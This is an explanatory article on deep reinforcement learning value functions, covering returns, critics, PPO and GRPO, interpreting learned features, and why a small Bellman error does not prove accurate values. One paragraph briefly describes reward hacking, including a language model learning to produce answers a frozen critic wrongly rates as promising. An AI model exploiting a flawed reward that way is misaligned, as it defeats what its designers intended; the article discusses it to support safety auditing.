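# Inspecting and evaluating value functions learned by deep reinforcement learning

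## What a value function is and why people inspect it

In reinforcement learning, a value function gives the total reward that an agent can expect to collect from a given situation onward. For a chess program that earns 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, it is the probability of winning from the current position. The oldest value functions were tables with one entry per situation, or weighted sums of a few quantities a programmer had picked by hand, and a person could read them directly. Machado notes in the course slides *CMPUT 365 Introduction to RL* that building such quantities went out of fashion with deep learning, and designers now feed raw input to a neural network and train it to predict the value. The network outputs a single number that doesn't show how the network arrived at it, and in most tasks nobody knows the correct value to compare it with. Inspecting a value function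 means checking these numbers and tracing what they depend on.

### States, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a loop. At each time step $t$, the agent observes the state $s_t$ of its environment and takes an action $a_t$. It then receives a reward $r_t$, a single number, and the environment moves to a new state. The designer of the task chooses the rewards. Sutton and Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook, give the examples of +1 for winning a game of chess and −1 for every step a robot spends inside a maze. The agent's policy, $\pi$, is the rule it uses to choose actions, where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$.

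The return is the total reward from a moment onward, with later rewards discounted:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by a tenth, and a task that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 10 instead of an infinite one.

Chance and the agent's own later choices make the return vary from one run to the next, so value functions are averages. Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines three of them:

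$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \text{ starting from } s\,]$$

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \text{ after taking } a \text{ in } s\,]$$

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

$V^\pi(s)$ is the average return of an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the average return if the agent first takes action $a$ in $s$, whatever the policy would have chosen, and then follows $\pi$. The advantage $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ is positive when $a$ is better than the policy's average in that state and negative when it is worse.

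### A corridor worked by hand

In a simple example, an agent moves along a row of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. It can step left or right from cells 1, 2 and 3, but stepping left from cell 1 hits a wall and leaves it in place. Entering cell 4 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one complete run of the task). Every other step gives a reward of 0, and the discount factor is 0.9.

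The first policy always steps right. From cell 3 the reward comes on the next step, so $V(3) = 1$. It comes one step later from cell 2 and two steps later from cell 1, so $V(2) = 0.9$ and $V(1) = 0.81$. A step left from cell 3 gives no reward and leads to cell 2, so $Q(3, \text{left}) = 0 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. Its advantage is $0.81 - 1 = -0.19$, because the detour delays the reward by two steps.

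Now let the agent toss a fair coin at every step. Nothing about the corridor or its rewards has changed, but each value now averages over two moves:

$$V(1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,0.9\,V(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,0.9\,V(2)$$

$$V(2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,0.9\,V(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,0.9\,V(3)$$

$$V(3) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,0.9\,V(2) + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Solving these equations gives the middle row of the table. An agent that always steps left never reaches the reward at all.

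| Policy | V(1) | V(2) | V(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Coin toss | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Always left | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So the value of cell 2 is undefined until someone names a policy. The policy keeps changing during training, so an estimate that was right an hour ago may be wrong now. Estimating value well also takes knowledge of the agent, not just general competence. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 was poor at estimating another model's chances of solving a maths problem when it knew too little about that model.

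The values also depend on the discount $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0$, the three cells would have values of 0, 0 and 1 for the always-right agent, because only the next reward would count. With $\gamma = 1$, all three would have a value of 1, and you could no longer tell from the values which cell is nearer the goal.

Value and reward are different quantities, although the value of cell 3 and the reward are both 1 here. The agent gets no reward for being in cell 3; the cell's value is a forecast of the reward for entering cell 4. The numbers differ in a grid that Sutton and Barto use, where an agent moves at random and loses 1 whenever it bumps into the edge. Leaving one special cell gives a reward of 10, but that cell's value is only 8.8 because the agent lands in a place from which it is likely to hit the edge. Leaving another gives a reward of 5, and that cell's value is 5.3 because the agent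 lands somewhere better.

A value function is also distinct from a policy, even the policy it describes. Under the coin-toss policy, $Q(2, \text{right})$ is 0.66 and $Q(2, \text{left})$ is 0.39, and right has the higher value in cells 1 and 3 as well. Someone who used these values to predict the agent's behaviour would expect it to always go right, but it goes left half the time.

### How a value network learns its estimates

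A network, or an output of a network, that estimates the value function during training is a critic. The corridor needs only a table of three numbers, but a game screen has far too many possible states for a table, so the critic computes its estimate $V_w(s)$ from the state by means of adjustable weights $w$. The course notes *On-policy prediction with approximation* give the general form of the update:

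$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,[U_t - V_w(s_t)]\,\nabla_w V_w(s_t)$$

The gradient $\nabla_w V_w(s_t)$ measures how much each weight affects the estimate, $\alpha$ is a small step size, and $U_t$ is a target used in place of the unknown true value.

With Monte Carlo training, the target is the return that the agent collected from $s_t$ to the end of the episode. The training program adds up the discounted rewards and moves the estimate toward the sum. Under the coin toss, half of all runs from cell 3 end at once with a return of 1. An eighth make one detour through cell 2 and return 0.81, and the others take longer and return less. The average over many runs approaches 0.74, although no single run returns that. Monte Carlo targets are therefore right on average, however bad the critic is, but they are noisy because every chance event up to the end of the episode affects them.

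Temporal-difference training does not wait for the end. It looks one step ahead and lets the critic's own estimate stand for everything after that, so the target is $r_t + \gamma V_w(s_{t+1})$. The gap between this target and the current estimate is the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_w(s_{t+1}) - V_w(s_t)$$

The average of the temporal-difference error over what can happen next is the Bellman error, which has its own section below. Suppose that all three corridor estimates start at 0, and that an agent repeatedly walks right, replacing each estimate with its target. The first walk changes only cell 3, to 1. The second changes cell 2 to 0.9, and the third changes cell 1 to 0.81, whereas Monte Carlo would have set all three on the first walk. In noisier tasks, temporal-difference learning is often much faster than Monte Carlo, because each target depends on the randomness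 of only one step. However, a wrong estimate in one state makes the targets of the states before it wrong too, and Murphy warns that with neural networks the process can diverge.

Many training methods need the advantage, since they work by making better-than-average actions more likely. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, gave the estimator that most of them now use. Generalised advantage estimation adds up the temporal-difference errors of the current step and all later ones, with shrinking weights:

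$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The parameter $\lambda$ ranges from 0 to 1. Setting it to 0 keeps only the first error, while setting it to 1 makes the intermediate estimates cancel, leaving the observed return minus $V_w(s_t)$.

To see the effect of $\lambda$, suppose the policy in the corridor always steps right and the critic is correct except in cell 2, where it gives 0.5 instead of 0.9. The true advantage of stepping right from cell 1 is zero, because the policy never does anything else. The temporal-difference error is $0.9 \times 0.5 - 0.81 = -0.36$ at cell 1 and $0.9 \times 1 - 0.5 = 0.40$ at cell 2. With $\lambda = 0$ the estimated advantage at cell 1 is −0.36, so training would discourage a good step. With $\lambda = 0.5$ it is −0.18, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is $-0.36 + 0.9 \times 0.40 = 0$, which is correct.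 Schulman and colleagues note more generally that setting $\lambda$ below 1 adds bias only where the value function is inaccurate. How much a critic's errors matter therefore depends partly on how much the training method relies on the critic.

### Where value networks appear

A Q-learning agent usually takes the action with the highest value estimate, but occasionally takes a random one to explore. It trains $Q$ toward the target $r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a')$. Because the target uses the maximum over next actions, $Q$ is meant to learn the values of the best possible policy, even when a worse policy gathered the data. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2013) introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN, which learned Atari games from screen images in this way.

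Actor-critic agents use a value function, the critic, to train a separate policy, the actor. After training, the critic can usually be deleted without changing what the agent does. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero still use a value network during play. They search through possible continuations and use the network to score the positions where the search stops.

Language-model training borrowed the actor-critic design in the form of proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or fragment of one), and the reward often comes only at the end, for instance for a correct answer. Much of the field has gone without critics, though. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), Shao, Wang and colleagues pointed out that the critic is typically another model about as large as the policy, and that it is hard to train to be accurate at every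 token when only the last token is rewarded. Their alternative, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of answers to the same question, 64 in their experiments. The advantage of every token in an answer is that answer's reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO also has no value network to keep calibrated as the policy changes, a benefit that *VIMPO* (2026) points out and that follows from the corridor example. However, GRPO can't credit individual steps, so if an answer starts well and goes wrong in its last line, every line gets the same blame.

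According to Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, open-source developers largely abandoned critics after the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 succeeded with GRPO, but interest has since returned. Their comparison of PPO, which uses a critic, with GRPO, which doesn't, suggests why. Across more than 1,200 training runs, PPO generally led when each update drew on few attempts, and GRPO caught up as the number grew. On long tasks in a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at 128 and 512 attempts per update and the methods tied at 2,048, though these tests had only one training run per setting. A critic seems worth using when each attempt takes a lot of time or compute, provided that its estimates are good enough.

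### What an inspector wants to know

People inspect a trained value network to learn whether its estimates are accurate, what it computes them from, and whether they will remain accurate in new situations.

A value function is accurate if its estimates match the average return under the same policy. The error is usually averaged over states, weighted by how often the agent visits each one, so the average can be low even when errors in rarely visited states are large. According to the course notes on approximation, reducing the error in visited states can also increase it elsewhere, because a network has far fewer weights than there are states.

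An accurate network may still base its estimates on the wrong feature. Suppose a critic receives an image of the corridor, and the floor happens to get darker toward cell 4. The critic could learn to measure either the distance to the goal or the darkness of the floor. Both would produce 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so no test in that corridor would tell them apart. If someone repaints the floor, only the critic that measures distance will keep working. Knowing what the estimates depend on therefore helps predict where they will fail, though only trials in changed corridors can confirm the prediction.

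The most common practical reason to inspect a value function is debugging. In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine shoots enemies and collects divers while its oxygen runs down. Mnih and colleagues plotted their agent's value estimate during play and saw it jump when an enemy appeared, peak as the torpedo was about to hit, and then fall back, as if the agent understood the game. *Graying the black box* (2016) examined a DQN agent on the same game and found that its estimates did not rise when a diver was within reach or already on board. The agent is rewarded for rescues only after the submarine has surfaced with six divers, and the training setup clipped large rewards, which shrank the bonus. The agent scored about 5,000 points, while human experts score about 100,000. The value estimates point to what the agent failed to learn, which the score alone does not show.

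Others want to explain an agent's decisions to the people who use it. *Action Q-Transformer* (2023) describes a Seaquest agent that produces one attention map for the state value and another for the advantage of each action. In its examples, the state-value map focused on the oxygen gauge only in frames where oxygen was running out. The map shows where the network's attention weights fall, but testing whether the value estimate depends on the gauge requires changing the gauge and checking whether the estimate changes.

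Safety auditors inspect value functions for signs of reward hacking, in which an agent maximises a reward function that fails to express what its designers wanted and so does something they did not intend. A high estimate for a situation that the designers would find alarming can warn them before the agent reaches it. *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) presents a method that generates game screens that the agent rates very high or very low, or where the gap between its best and worst action is widest, and a person then checks them for faults. A critic's errors matter more when its estimates are used as the reward. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a frozen critic's calibrated value is the only reward for further training of a language model, so the model learns to produce any answer that the critic wrongly rates as promising.

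## Why features learned by a deep network are hard to display

A value function is easy to read when a person has chosen its features and the function simply adds them up. A linear value function works this way. It multiplies each feature $x_i(s)$ of the state by a weight $w_i$ and sums the results:

$$V(s) = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x}(s) = w_1 x_1(s) + w_2 x_2(s) + \dots + w_d x_d(s)$$

The designer writes the features, and training sets only the weights. Suppose someone builds such a value function for Seaquest from three features, and training produces the weights below.

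| Feature | In this state | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen left (0 to 1) | 0.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Enemies on screen | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Divers on board | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The contributions in the table add up to the estimate of 10. If one enemy leaves the screen, the estimate falls to 8. *Graying the black box* found a DQN agent whose values did not rise when it had a diver. In a table like this one, that fault would be easy to see as a weight near zero on divers. The contributions are safer to compare than the weights, because the weights depend on the units. Measuring oxygen as a percentage instead of a fraction would shrink its weight from 6 to 0.06 but leave its contribution at 3.

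A plain sum can't make one feature's effect depend on another feature. In Seaquest, a submarine that surfaces with a diver on board refills its oxygen, while one that surfaces without a diver loses a life. Low oxygen is therefore much worse with no diver on board, but the sum above subtracts the same amount either way. The designer can add a fourth feature that equals 1 when oxygen is low and no diver is on board, but must first notice that it is needed.

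### Tile coding and the Mountain Car map

Mountain Car is a standard test problem whose whole value function fits in one picture. A car in a valley has an engine too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it has to rock back and forth to build up speed. *Improving Performance in Reinforcement Learning by Breaking Generalization in Neural Networks* (Ghiassian, Rafiee and colleagues, 2020) uses a version in which the position runs from −1.2 to 0.6 and the velocity from −0.07 to 0.07. The agent gets a reward of −1 on every step until it passes the top, with no discounting, so the value of a state is minus the number of steps the car still needs.

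A weighted sum of position and velocity would fit this function badly, because a fast car at the bottom may be closer to escaping than a slow one halfway up. Tile coding gives the linear function better features. It lays several slightly offset grids over the plane of positions and velocities. Each grid cell, or tile, is a feature that equals 1 when the state lies inside it and 0 otherwise. With eight grids, exactly eight features equal 1 in any state, and the value is the sum of their weights. Training on one state also changes the estimates of nearby states, in proportion to the number of tiles they share with it, but doesn't change the estimates of distant states.

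To display the function, one computes this sum at many points and colours the plane by value. A sharp edge on the finished map separates states where the car has just enough speed to reach the top from states where it will have to roll back for another run-up. The map is also useful during training. If all weights start at 0, unvisited states are overestimated, since the true values are negative. The estimates then fall wherever the car goes, so a map from the first episode shows rings of low value along the car's swings through the valley.

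### Go patterns with learned weights

The method also worked with far more features than anyone could choose one by one. Silver, Sutton and Müller (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning of Local Shape in the Game of Go*, listed every arrangement of black stones, white stones and empty points in small rectangles, from a single point up to 3 by 3. Each arrangement was a feature that equalled 1 when it appeared on the board. Some features applied only at a particular place, and others anywhere. Variants also counted the empty points next to a group of stones, which brought the total to about 1.5 million weights. Temporal-difference learning set the weights as the program played against itself, with a reward of 1 for a win.

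Every weight belonged to a pattern that one could draw, so a Go player could check whether the weight made sense. The two-point patterns showed that stones in the corner are bad and connected stones are strong. Larger patterns gave credit for cutting the opponent's stones apart and for making two "eyes" in a corner, which keep a group safe from capture. The program turned the sum of the weights into a winning probability with an S-shaped function, so a weight's effect depends on the probability before it is added. A pattern with a weight of 0.5 raises an even position from 50% to 62%, but a 95% position only to 97%.

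Even these weights had to be interpreted with care, because many different sets of weights could produce the same values. One feature stood for a black stone anywhere, and others for a black stone at particular points. If you add 0.1 to the first weight and subtract 0.1 from all the others, no position's value changes, but someone reading the weights would judge each point differently. Silver and colleagues dealt with this by training the weights for each set of patterns on the error of a prediction that used only that set and more general ones. The weights for general patterns then captured as much of the value as they could, and those for specific patterns held only corrections.

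The program reached a rating of 1,140 on a public Go server, or 1,070 without the variants that counted empty points. A simple program that only counted empty neighbouring points was rated 850, and the strongest program 1,860. The pattern-based program often defended groups of stones that could not be saved, as one might expect from features that cover at most nine points. A follow-up paper, *Temporal difference search* (Silver, Sutton and Müller, 2012), combined a million such patterns with simulated games and a conventional search. The resulting program beat every traditional program on the server, so features that people could draw were still competitive then.

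### What changes when the network learns the features

Deep value networks usually still end in a weighted sum. *Linear Feature Encoding for Reinforcement Learning* describes the typical deep agent as a network that constructs features, followed by a linear value function. Machado likewise labels the last hidden layer as the learned features. If $\phi(s)$ stands for that layer's activations and $b$ for a constant, then

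$$V(s) = \mathbf{w} \cdot \phi(s) + b$$

An inspector can therefore make the same table as for Seaquest, with one row per neuron. The row for neuron 37 might show an activation of 0.9, a weight of 2, and their product, 1.8, as its contribution, but it would have no descriptive name for the neuron.

We could look for a name by plotting the neuron's output over all possible inputs, as with a tile, but there are too many inputs. A standard Atari agent receives four greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, compared with two in Mountain Car. A map can vary two of these numbers and hold the rest fixed, but the picture then depends on the fixed values, and most combinations of pixels aren't game screens. *An Atari Model Zoo* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) points out that the console's own memory holds the full state of the game in only 1,024 bits, but that is still far too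 many to plot.

Learned features can be hard to display even when the network's input is small, as in Mountain Car. Ghiassian and colleagues trained a network on this task for 500 episodes and drew heat maps of individual neurons' responses over position and velocity. When the network received these two numbers directly, the neurons responded over broad regions. This is because networks usually use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output a weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A ReLU in the first layer is therefore active everywhere on one side of a straight line across the map. When the network received tile-coded inputs instead, two of the four neurons shown responded only in small areas.

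Broad neurons make local features by cancelling each other out. Take a single input $x$ and three ReLUs:

$$\max(0, x-1) - 2\max(0, x-2) + \max(0, x-3)$$

This sum has a small peak. It rises from 0 at $x = 1$ to 1 at $x = 2$, returns to 0 at $x = 3$, and stays at 0 from there on. At $x = 10$ the three terms are 9, −16 and 7, so a table of contributions would show three large entries for a state where the feature is absent. Nobody could recognise the peak from any one neuron.

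Trained networks spread simple tasks over many neurons. A game of Pong can be described with roughly five numbers, the positions and velocities of the ball and paddles. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) trained Pong agents with 64 neurons in the first layer after the image filters and found 58 to 64 of them active, using a lenient threshold of 0.01 for average activation. Stronger evidence comes from two agents that played at expert level. All 64 neurons in the layer before their value output were active, but the neurons' joint activity varied along only about 12 independent directions. A display with one panel per neuron would repeat those dozen signals in different mixtures.

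Norton also trained agents whose image filters stayed at their random starting values. These agents used only 1 to 11 of the 64 neurons in the first layer after the filters, and switching those neurons off reduced the agents to random play. In one agent with three active neurons, Norton could tell neurons that encoded the value from neurons that distinguished actions, and predicted the value estimate with an $R^2$ of 0.993. So learned features can be few enough to study one at a time. However, Norton reports the next layer for three of these networks, and 46 to 57 of the 64 neurons in that layer were active.

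Deleting connections also makes a network smaller, but it does not show what the remaining neurons represent. *Sparse Gaussian-Mixture-Model Q-Functions via Hadamard Overparametrization for Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this objection to sparse versions of DQN. Its own Q-function is a sum of bell-shaped bumps, each with a centre in the state space, and after training the centres cluster in the region that matters for the task. One can plot these centres, but not the connections left in a sparse DQN, because those have no location in the state space.

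### Neurons with several meanings

A neuron may respond to several unrelated things, in which case researchers call it polysemantic. This can happen when a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature is then a direction in the layer's activations, meaning a particular mixture of neurons, and the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) gives both polysemanticity and superposition as reasons why individual dimensions are hard to interpret, although it studies robot policies, not value networks.

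Suppose a Seaquest network has two neurons for three features. An enemy nearby sets the neurons to (1, 0), low oxygen sets them to (0, 1), and a diver nearby sets them to (0.7, 0.7). The network can tell the features apart as long as they rarely occur together. If the value weights are 2 and −1, an enemy adds 2 to the value and low oxygen subtracts 1. A diver adds $0.7 \times 2 - 0.7 \times 1 = 0.7$, but the table of contributions shows this as +1.4 from the first neuron and −0.7 from the second. Someone who had labelled the second neuron "low oxygen" would wrongly conclude from the −0.7 that the agent was short of oxygen, when the neuron was responding to a diver.

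The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites dense activations as a few active features. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) applies one to a robot policy. Some neurons can be interpreted without one. Such and colleagues watched the activations of an agent playing Seaquest and noticed a neuron that fired for submarines. They then searched the agent's games for the image patches that activated the neuron most, and these showed submarines too. However, a neuron can also respond more weakly to something else, which a search for its strongest responses can miss. The neuron was also several steps away from the output, so we can't tell from what it detects whether submarines raise or lower the value. The team also tried working backwards from the output, but the images they generated to maximise a DQN agent's value outputs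 were not interpretable.

### Many feature sets, and features that move

The ambiguity in the Go weights is worse when the network chooses the features as well. Let $o$ be the oxygen level and $e$ the number of enemies, and take the value $6o + 2e$. Another network could compute $u = o + e$ and $v = o - e$ instead, with the value $4u + 2v$. The two formulas agree in every state, so no comparison of values could show which features a network uses. More generally, any invertible matrix $M$ turns one set of features and weights into another with the same values:

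$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \phi(s) = (M^{-\top}\mathbf{w}) \cdot (M\phi(s))$$

ReLUs rule out some of these alternatives, because they can't output negative numbers, but they still allow any reordering or positive rescaling of the neurons. Training starts from random weights, so two runs of the same program can end with different features. For this reason, Such and colleagues compared agents by the console's memory, which means the same thing in every run, rather than by their hidden layers. This comparison shows which situations each agent reaches, but not how its network represents them.

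Features can also change within a single run. As the policy improves, the agent visits new states, and training on those can overwrite what the network had learned about the old ones, a problem known as catastrophic interference. In temporal-difference training, the targets also change because they include the network's own estimates. A label that was right for a neuron may therefore be wrong later in training, so an inspector has to check it again on each saved copy of the network. The set of active neurons can settle early. In three of Norton's agents with random filters, it stopped changing after 15 to 30 million steps, which was 35 to 105 million steps before the agents began to win. The weights of those neurons may still have been changing.

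### Early displays of deep agents

The first displays for deep agents did not require interpreting individual neurons. One of them, the value trace, plots the network's estimate against time during an episode. It works for any input because it uses only the network's output. Mnih and colleagues used one in 2013 to show a DQN agent's estimate rising and falling as the agent shot an enemy in Seaquest. But many things change between two frames, so a jump when an enemy appears may have another cause. A trace also omits states the agent did not visit. And it can look sensible when the estimates are wrong, since doubling them all would leave the peaks and dips in the same places.

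Researchers soon added maps of the hidden layer made with t-SNE, which places points on a plane so that similar ones end up close together. *Graying the black box* recorded a DQN agent's last hidden layer in 120,000 game states and plotted each state as a dot coloured by its value estimate. Programs written for the study extracted labels from the screen, such as the player's position or the number of missing bricks. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the dots formed clusters according to the ball's position and direction. The value estimates rose as the agent dug a tunnel through the wall and peaked when the tunnel was open, because the ball could then bounce above the bricks and score many points.

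One cluster in the Breakout map came from an emulator bug that let the ball through a tunnel that was not fully open. The agent valued these states as highly as those with an open tunnel, although the screen looked different. "Graying the Black Box: Understanding DQNs" takes this as evidence that the features reflect what happens next in the game as well as how the screen looks. The Seaquest map separated states with and without a diver on board, but having a diver did not raise the value. The last layer can therefore contain information that the value estimate hardly uses, so finding a feature there does not prove that the value depends on it.

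The axes of these maps do not correspond to features, and the distances between clusters are unreliable because t-SNE mainly preserves which points are neighbours. The interpretation comes from the labels. *Graying the black box* describes hand-made labels as very powerful but notes that they take manual work. Labels can also reveal only what somebody thought to label, so a cluster of states with low oxygen may differ from other clusters in ways that nobody labelled.

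An inspector can draw a map similar to the Mountain Car one by moving a single object in a frozen scene. The inspector takes one game screen, redraws the agent or the ball at every possible position, and colours each position by the network's estimate. Since nothing else moves, the object's position must cause the differences. The map holds only for that scene. In Seaquest, a map drawn with a full oxygen tank is a poor guide to the network's estimates when the tank is empty. Some of the edited screens could never occur in play, and if the network takes four stacked frames as input, the inspector has to move the object in all of them, or it will seem to jump.

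The map also can't show which aspect of the position matters. In the corridor with the darkening floor, a critic that measures distance and one that measures darkness would produce the same map.

### Measuring features without naming them

Researchers can also measure a layer as a whole, without working out what any neuron represents. Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022) did this in *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning* to find out which features are useful for more than one task. They trained DQN agents to reach a goal in a small maze, shown as a 15 by 15 colour image, then froze each network up to the layer they treated as its features. They trained a new value function on those features for a different goal. The features counted as transferring if it learned faster than an agent that started from scratch. The team varied the type of neuron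 and gave some agents an extra prediction task, such as forecasting the next state's features. They tested 150 sets of features on 173 goal positions, or 25,950 combinations, and scored the features on six properties.

| Property | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| Complexity reduction | The value changes only gently as the features change |
| Dynamics awareness | Consecutive states have more similar features than random pairs |
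| Diversity | States with similar values can still have different features |
| Orthogonality | The features of different states overlap little |
| Sparsity | Most features are zero in any one state |
| Non-interference | Training on some states does little harm to estimates elsewhere |

When the new value function was linear in the learned features, no learned features beat starting from scratch, even for another goal in the same maze. Transfer worked only with a small non-linear network on top. Tiles could at least have represented the new values, because each tile stands for the same place whatever the goal is. Wang and colleagues suggest that reusable features may emerge in earlier layers. If so, someone who inspects only the last layer may find features that make sense only for the current reward.

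The type of neuron affected transfer more than any extra prediction task did. Features from ordinary ReLUs often transferred to goals similar to the original one, but did worse than learning from scratch on less similar goals. A fuzzy tiling activation instead sorts each neuron's output into 20 bins with soft edges, much like tile coding inside the network. It turned 32 numbers into 640 mostly inactive features, which transferred to nearly all goals. The best features had high complexity reduction and middling scores for sparsity and orthogonality, and features with the most extreme scores were never the best.

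These scores do not identify what a layer represents. Wang and colleagues write that "we do not truly know the semantics of what is learned". ReLU networks with similar scores often differed widely in how well they transferred. The scores mostly levelled off at about the time the agent's return did, but the neurons may have kept changing, since two neurons could swap roles without affecting sparsity or orthogonality.

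The team repeated the test with Rainbow, a stronger descendant of DQN, on different modes of Freeway, Space Invaders and Breakout. Features from the default mode generally helped the agent learn the other modes, and they again had high complexity reduction. Dynamics awareness had been fairly high in the best maze features, but it was medium to low in all three games. In two of them, training had reduced it. The researchers suspect this property depends on the environment. The walls of the maze never move, whereas a good player of Space Invaders or Breakout gradually clears the screen.

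## Why a small Bellman error does not show that the values are right

The true values are usually unknown, so an inspector usually can't check a critic by comparing its estimates with them. The inspector can still check whether the estimates are consistent with one another. For example, if a critic gives 0.81 for cell 1 of the corridor and 0.9 for cell 2, and the step between them earns no reward, the two estimates are consistent at a discount of 0.9, because 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. But estimates can be almost perfectly consistent and still be far from the true values.

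### The Bellman equation and two kinds of error

The return from now on equals the next reward plus the discounted return from the next step on. Averaging both sides gives the Bellman equation, which true values always satisfy:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s',a')\,]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the policy takes there. The three equations for the coin-toss policy in the corridor were Bellman equations, written for $V$ instead of $Q$.

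A critic's estimate $Q$ usually breaks this equation by some amount. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, define the Bellman error as that amount, and the value error as the distance from the truth:

$$\epsilon(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}\,[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\,]$$

$$\Delta(s,a) = Q(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a)$$

The Bellman error is the average temporal-difference error with its sign reversed. It contains only rewards and the critic's estimates, so recorded play may be enough to compute it. But the value error contains $Q^\pi$, which is unknown.

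To relate the two, replace each estimate in the Bellman error with the true value plus its error, $Q = Q^\pi + \Delta$:

$$\epsilon(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) + \Delta(s,a) - \mathbb{E}\,[\,r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s',a')\,] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,[\Delta(s',a')]$$

By the Bellman equation, the first and third terms are equal and cancel. What remains is

$$\epsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,[\Delta(s',a')]$$

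The Bellman error is the value error at the current step minus the discounted value error at the next step. If both estimates are too high by similar amounts, the subtraction cancels most of the error.

### How errors cancel

If a critic overestimates every value by 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, its Bellman error is $1 - 0.99 = 0.01$ everywhere. If another critic is also off by 1 everywhere, but too high or too low at random, its Bellman error has a size of 0.01 when two successive errors have the same sign and 1.99 when they have opposite signs, which averages to 1. The two critics are equally inaccurate, but the biased one has a Bellman error a hundred times smaller. A critic that overestimated every value by 100 would have a Bellman error of 1, the same as the average for the critic with random errors of 1.

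Real critics probably resemble the biased one more often, because successive states tend to look alike and a network tends to make similar errors on similar inputs.

The end of an episode can expose a bias. Take the always-right policy in the corridor, where $\gamma$ is 0.9, and add 1 to all three correct estimates. The Bellman error is 0.1 in cells 1 and 2 but 1 in cell 3, because the episode ends on the next step, and the value after the end is 0 by definition. Nothing is left to cancel the error. Discounting the three Bellman errors and adding them up gives $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.81 \times 1 = 1$, which is the value error in cell 1. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that this always works. The value error of a state and action is the expected discounted sum of all the Bellman errors that the policy will meet from there on:

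$$\Delta(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\,[\,\epsilon(s_t,a_t) + \gamma\,\epsilon(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) + \gamma^2\epsilon(s_{t+2},a_{t+2}) + \dots]$$

In a long task, many tiny Bellman errors can add up to a large value error. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a Bellman error of 0.01 on every step gives a value error of 1.

This sum depends on the signs of the Bellman errors. People who want a single score usually average the absolute or squared errors, which throws the signs away. The score then only limits how large the value error can be. If $C$ is the average absolute Bellman error over the states and actions that the policy visits, then

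$$\frac{C}{1+\gamma} \;\le\; \text{average absolute value error} \;\le\; \frac{C}{1-\gamma}$$

With $C = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the average value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. It is 100 if the critic's values are too high by the same amount everywhere. It is about 0.5 if the critic's errors flip sign at every step, as when an agent moves back and forth between a state that the critic overestimates and one that it underestimates equally. From these limits alone, we can conclude that one critic is more accurate than another only if its Bellman error is more than 199 times smaller.

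### What a missing transition allows

Those limits hold only if the average includes every state and action the policy would reach. A recorded dataset rarely includes them all, and when some are missing, the value error has no upper limit.

Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two states and a reward of 0 everywhere, so every true value is 0. The dataset contains only one transition, from state 0 to state 1. If the critic gives 99 for state 0 and 100 for state 1, then at $\gamma = 0.99$ the Bellman error on that transition is $99 - 0.99 \times 100 = 0$, but the value error for state 0 is 99. The Bellman error is 0 whenever the estimate for state 0 is 0.99 times the estimate for state 1, however large the two estimates are. Conversely, if the critic gives 0 for state 0 and −100 for state 1, the estimate for state 0 is exactly right, but its Bellman error is 99.

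Such gaps are normal when one policy collects the data and an inspector wants the values of another. The Bellman error then uses $Q(s',a')$ for the action $a'$ that the policy under study would take, but the dataset records what happened after some other action, so no recorded reward constrains $Q(s',a')$.

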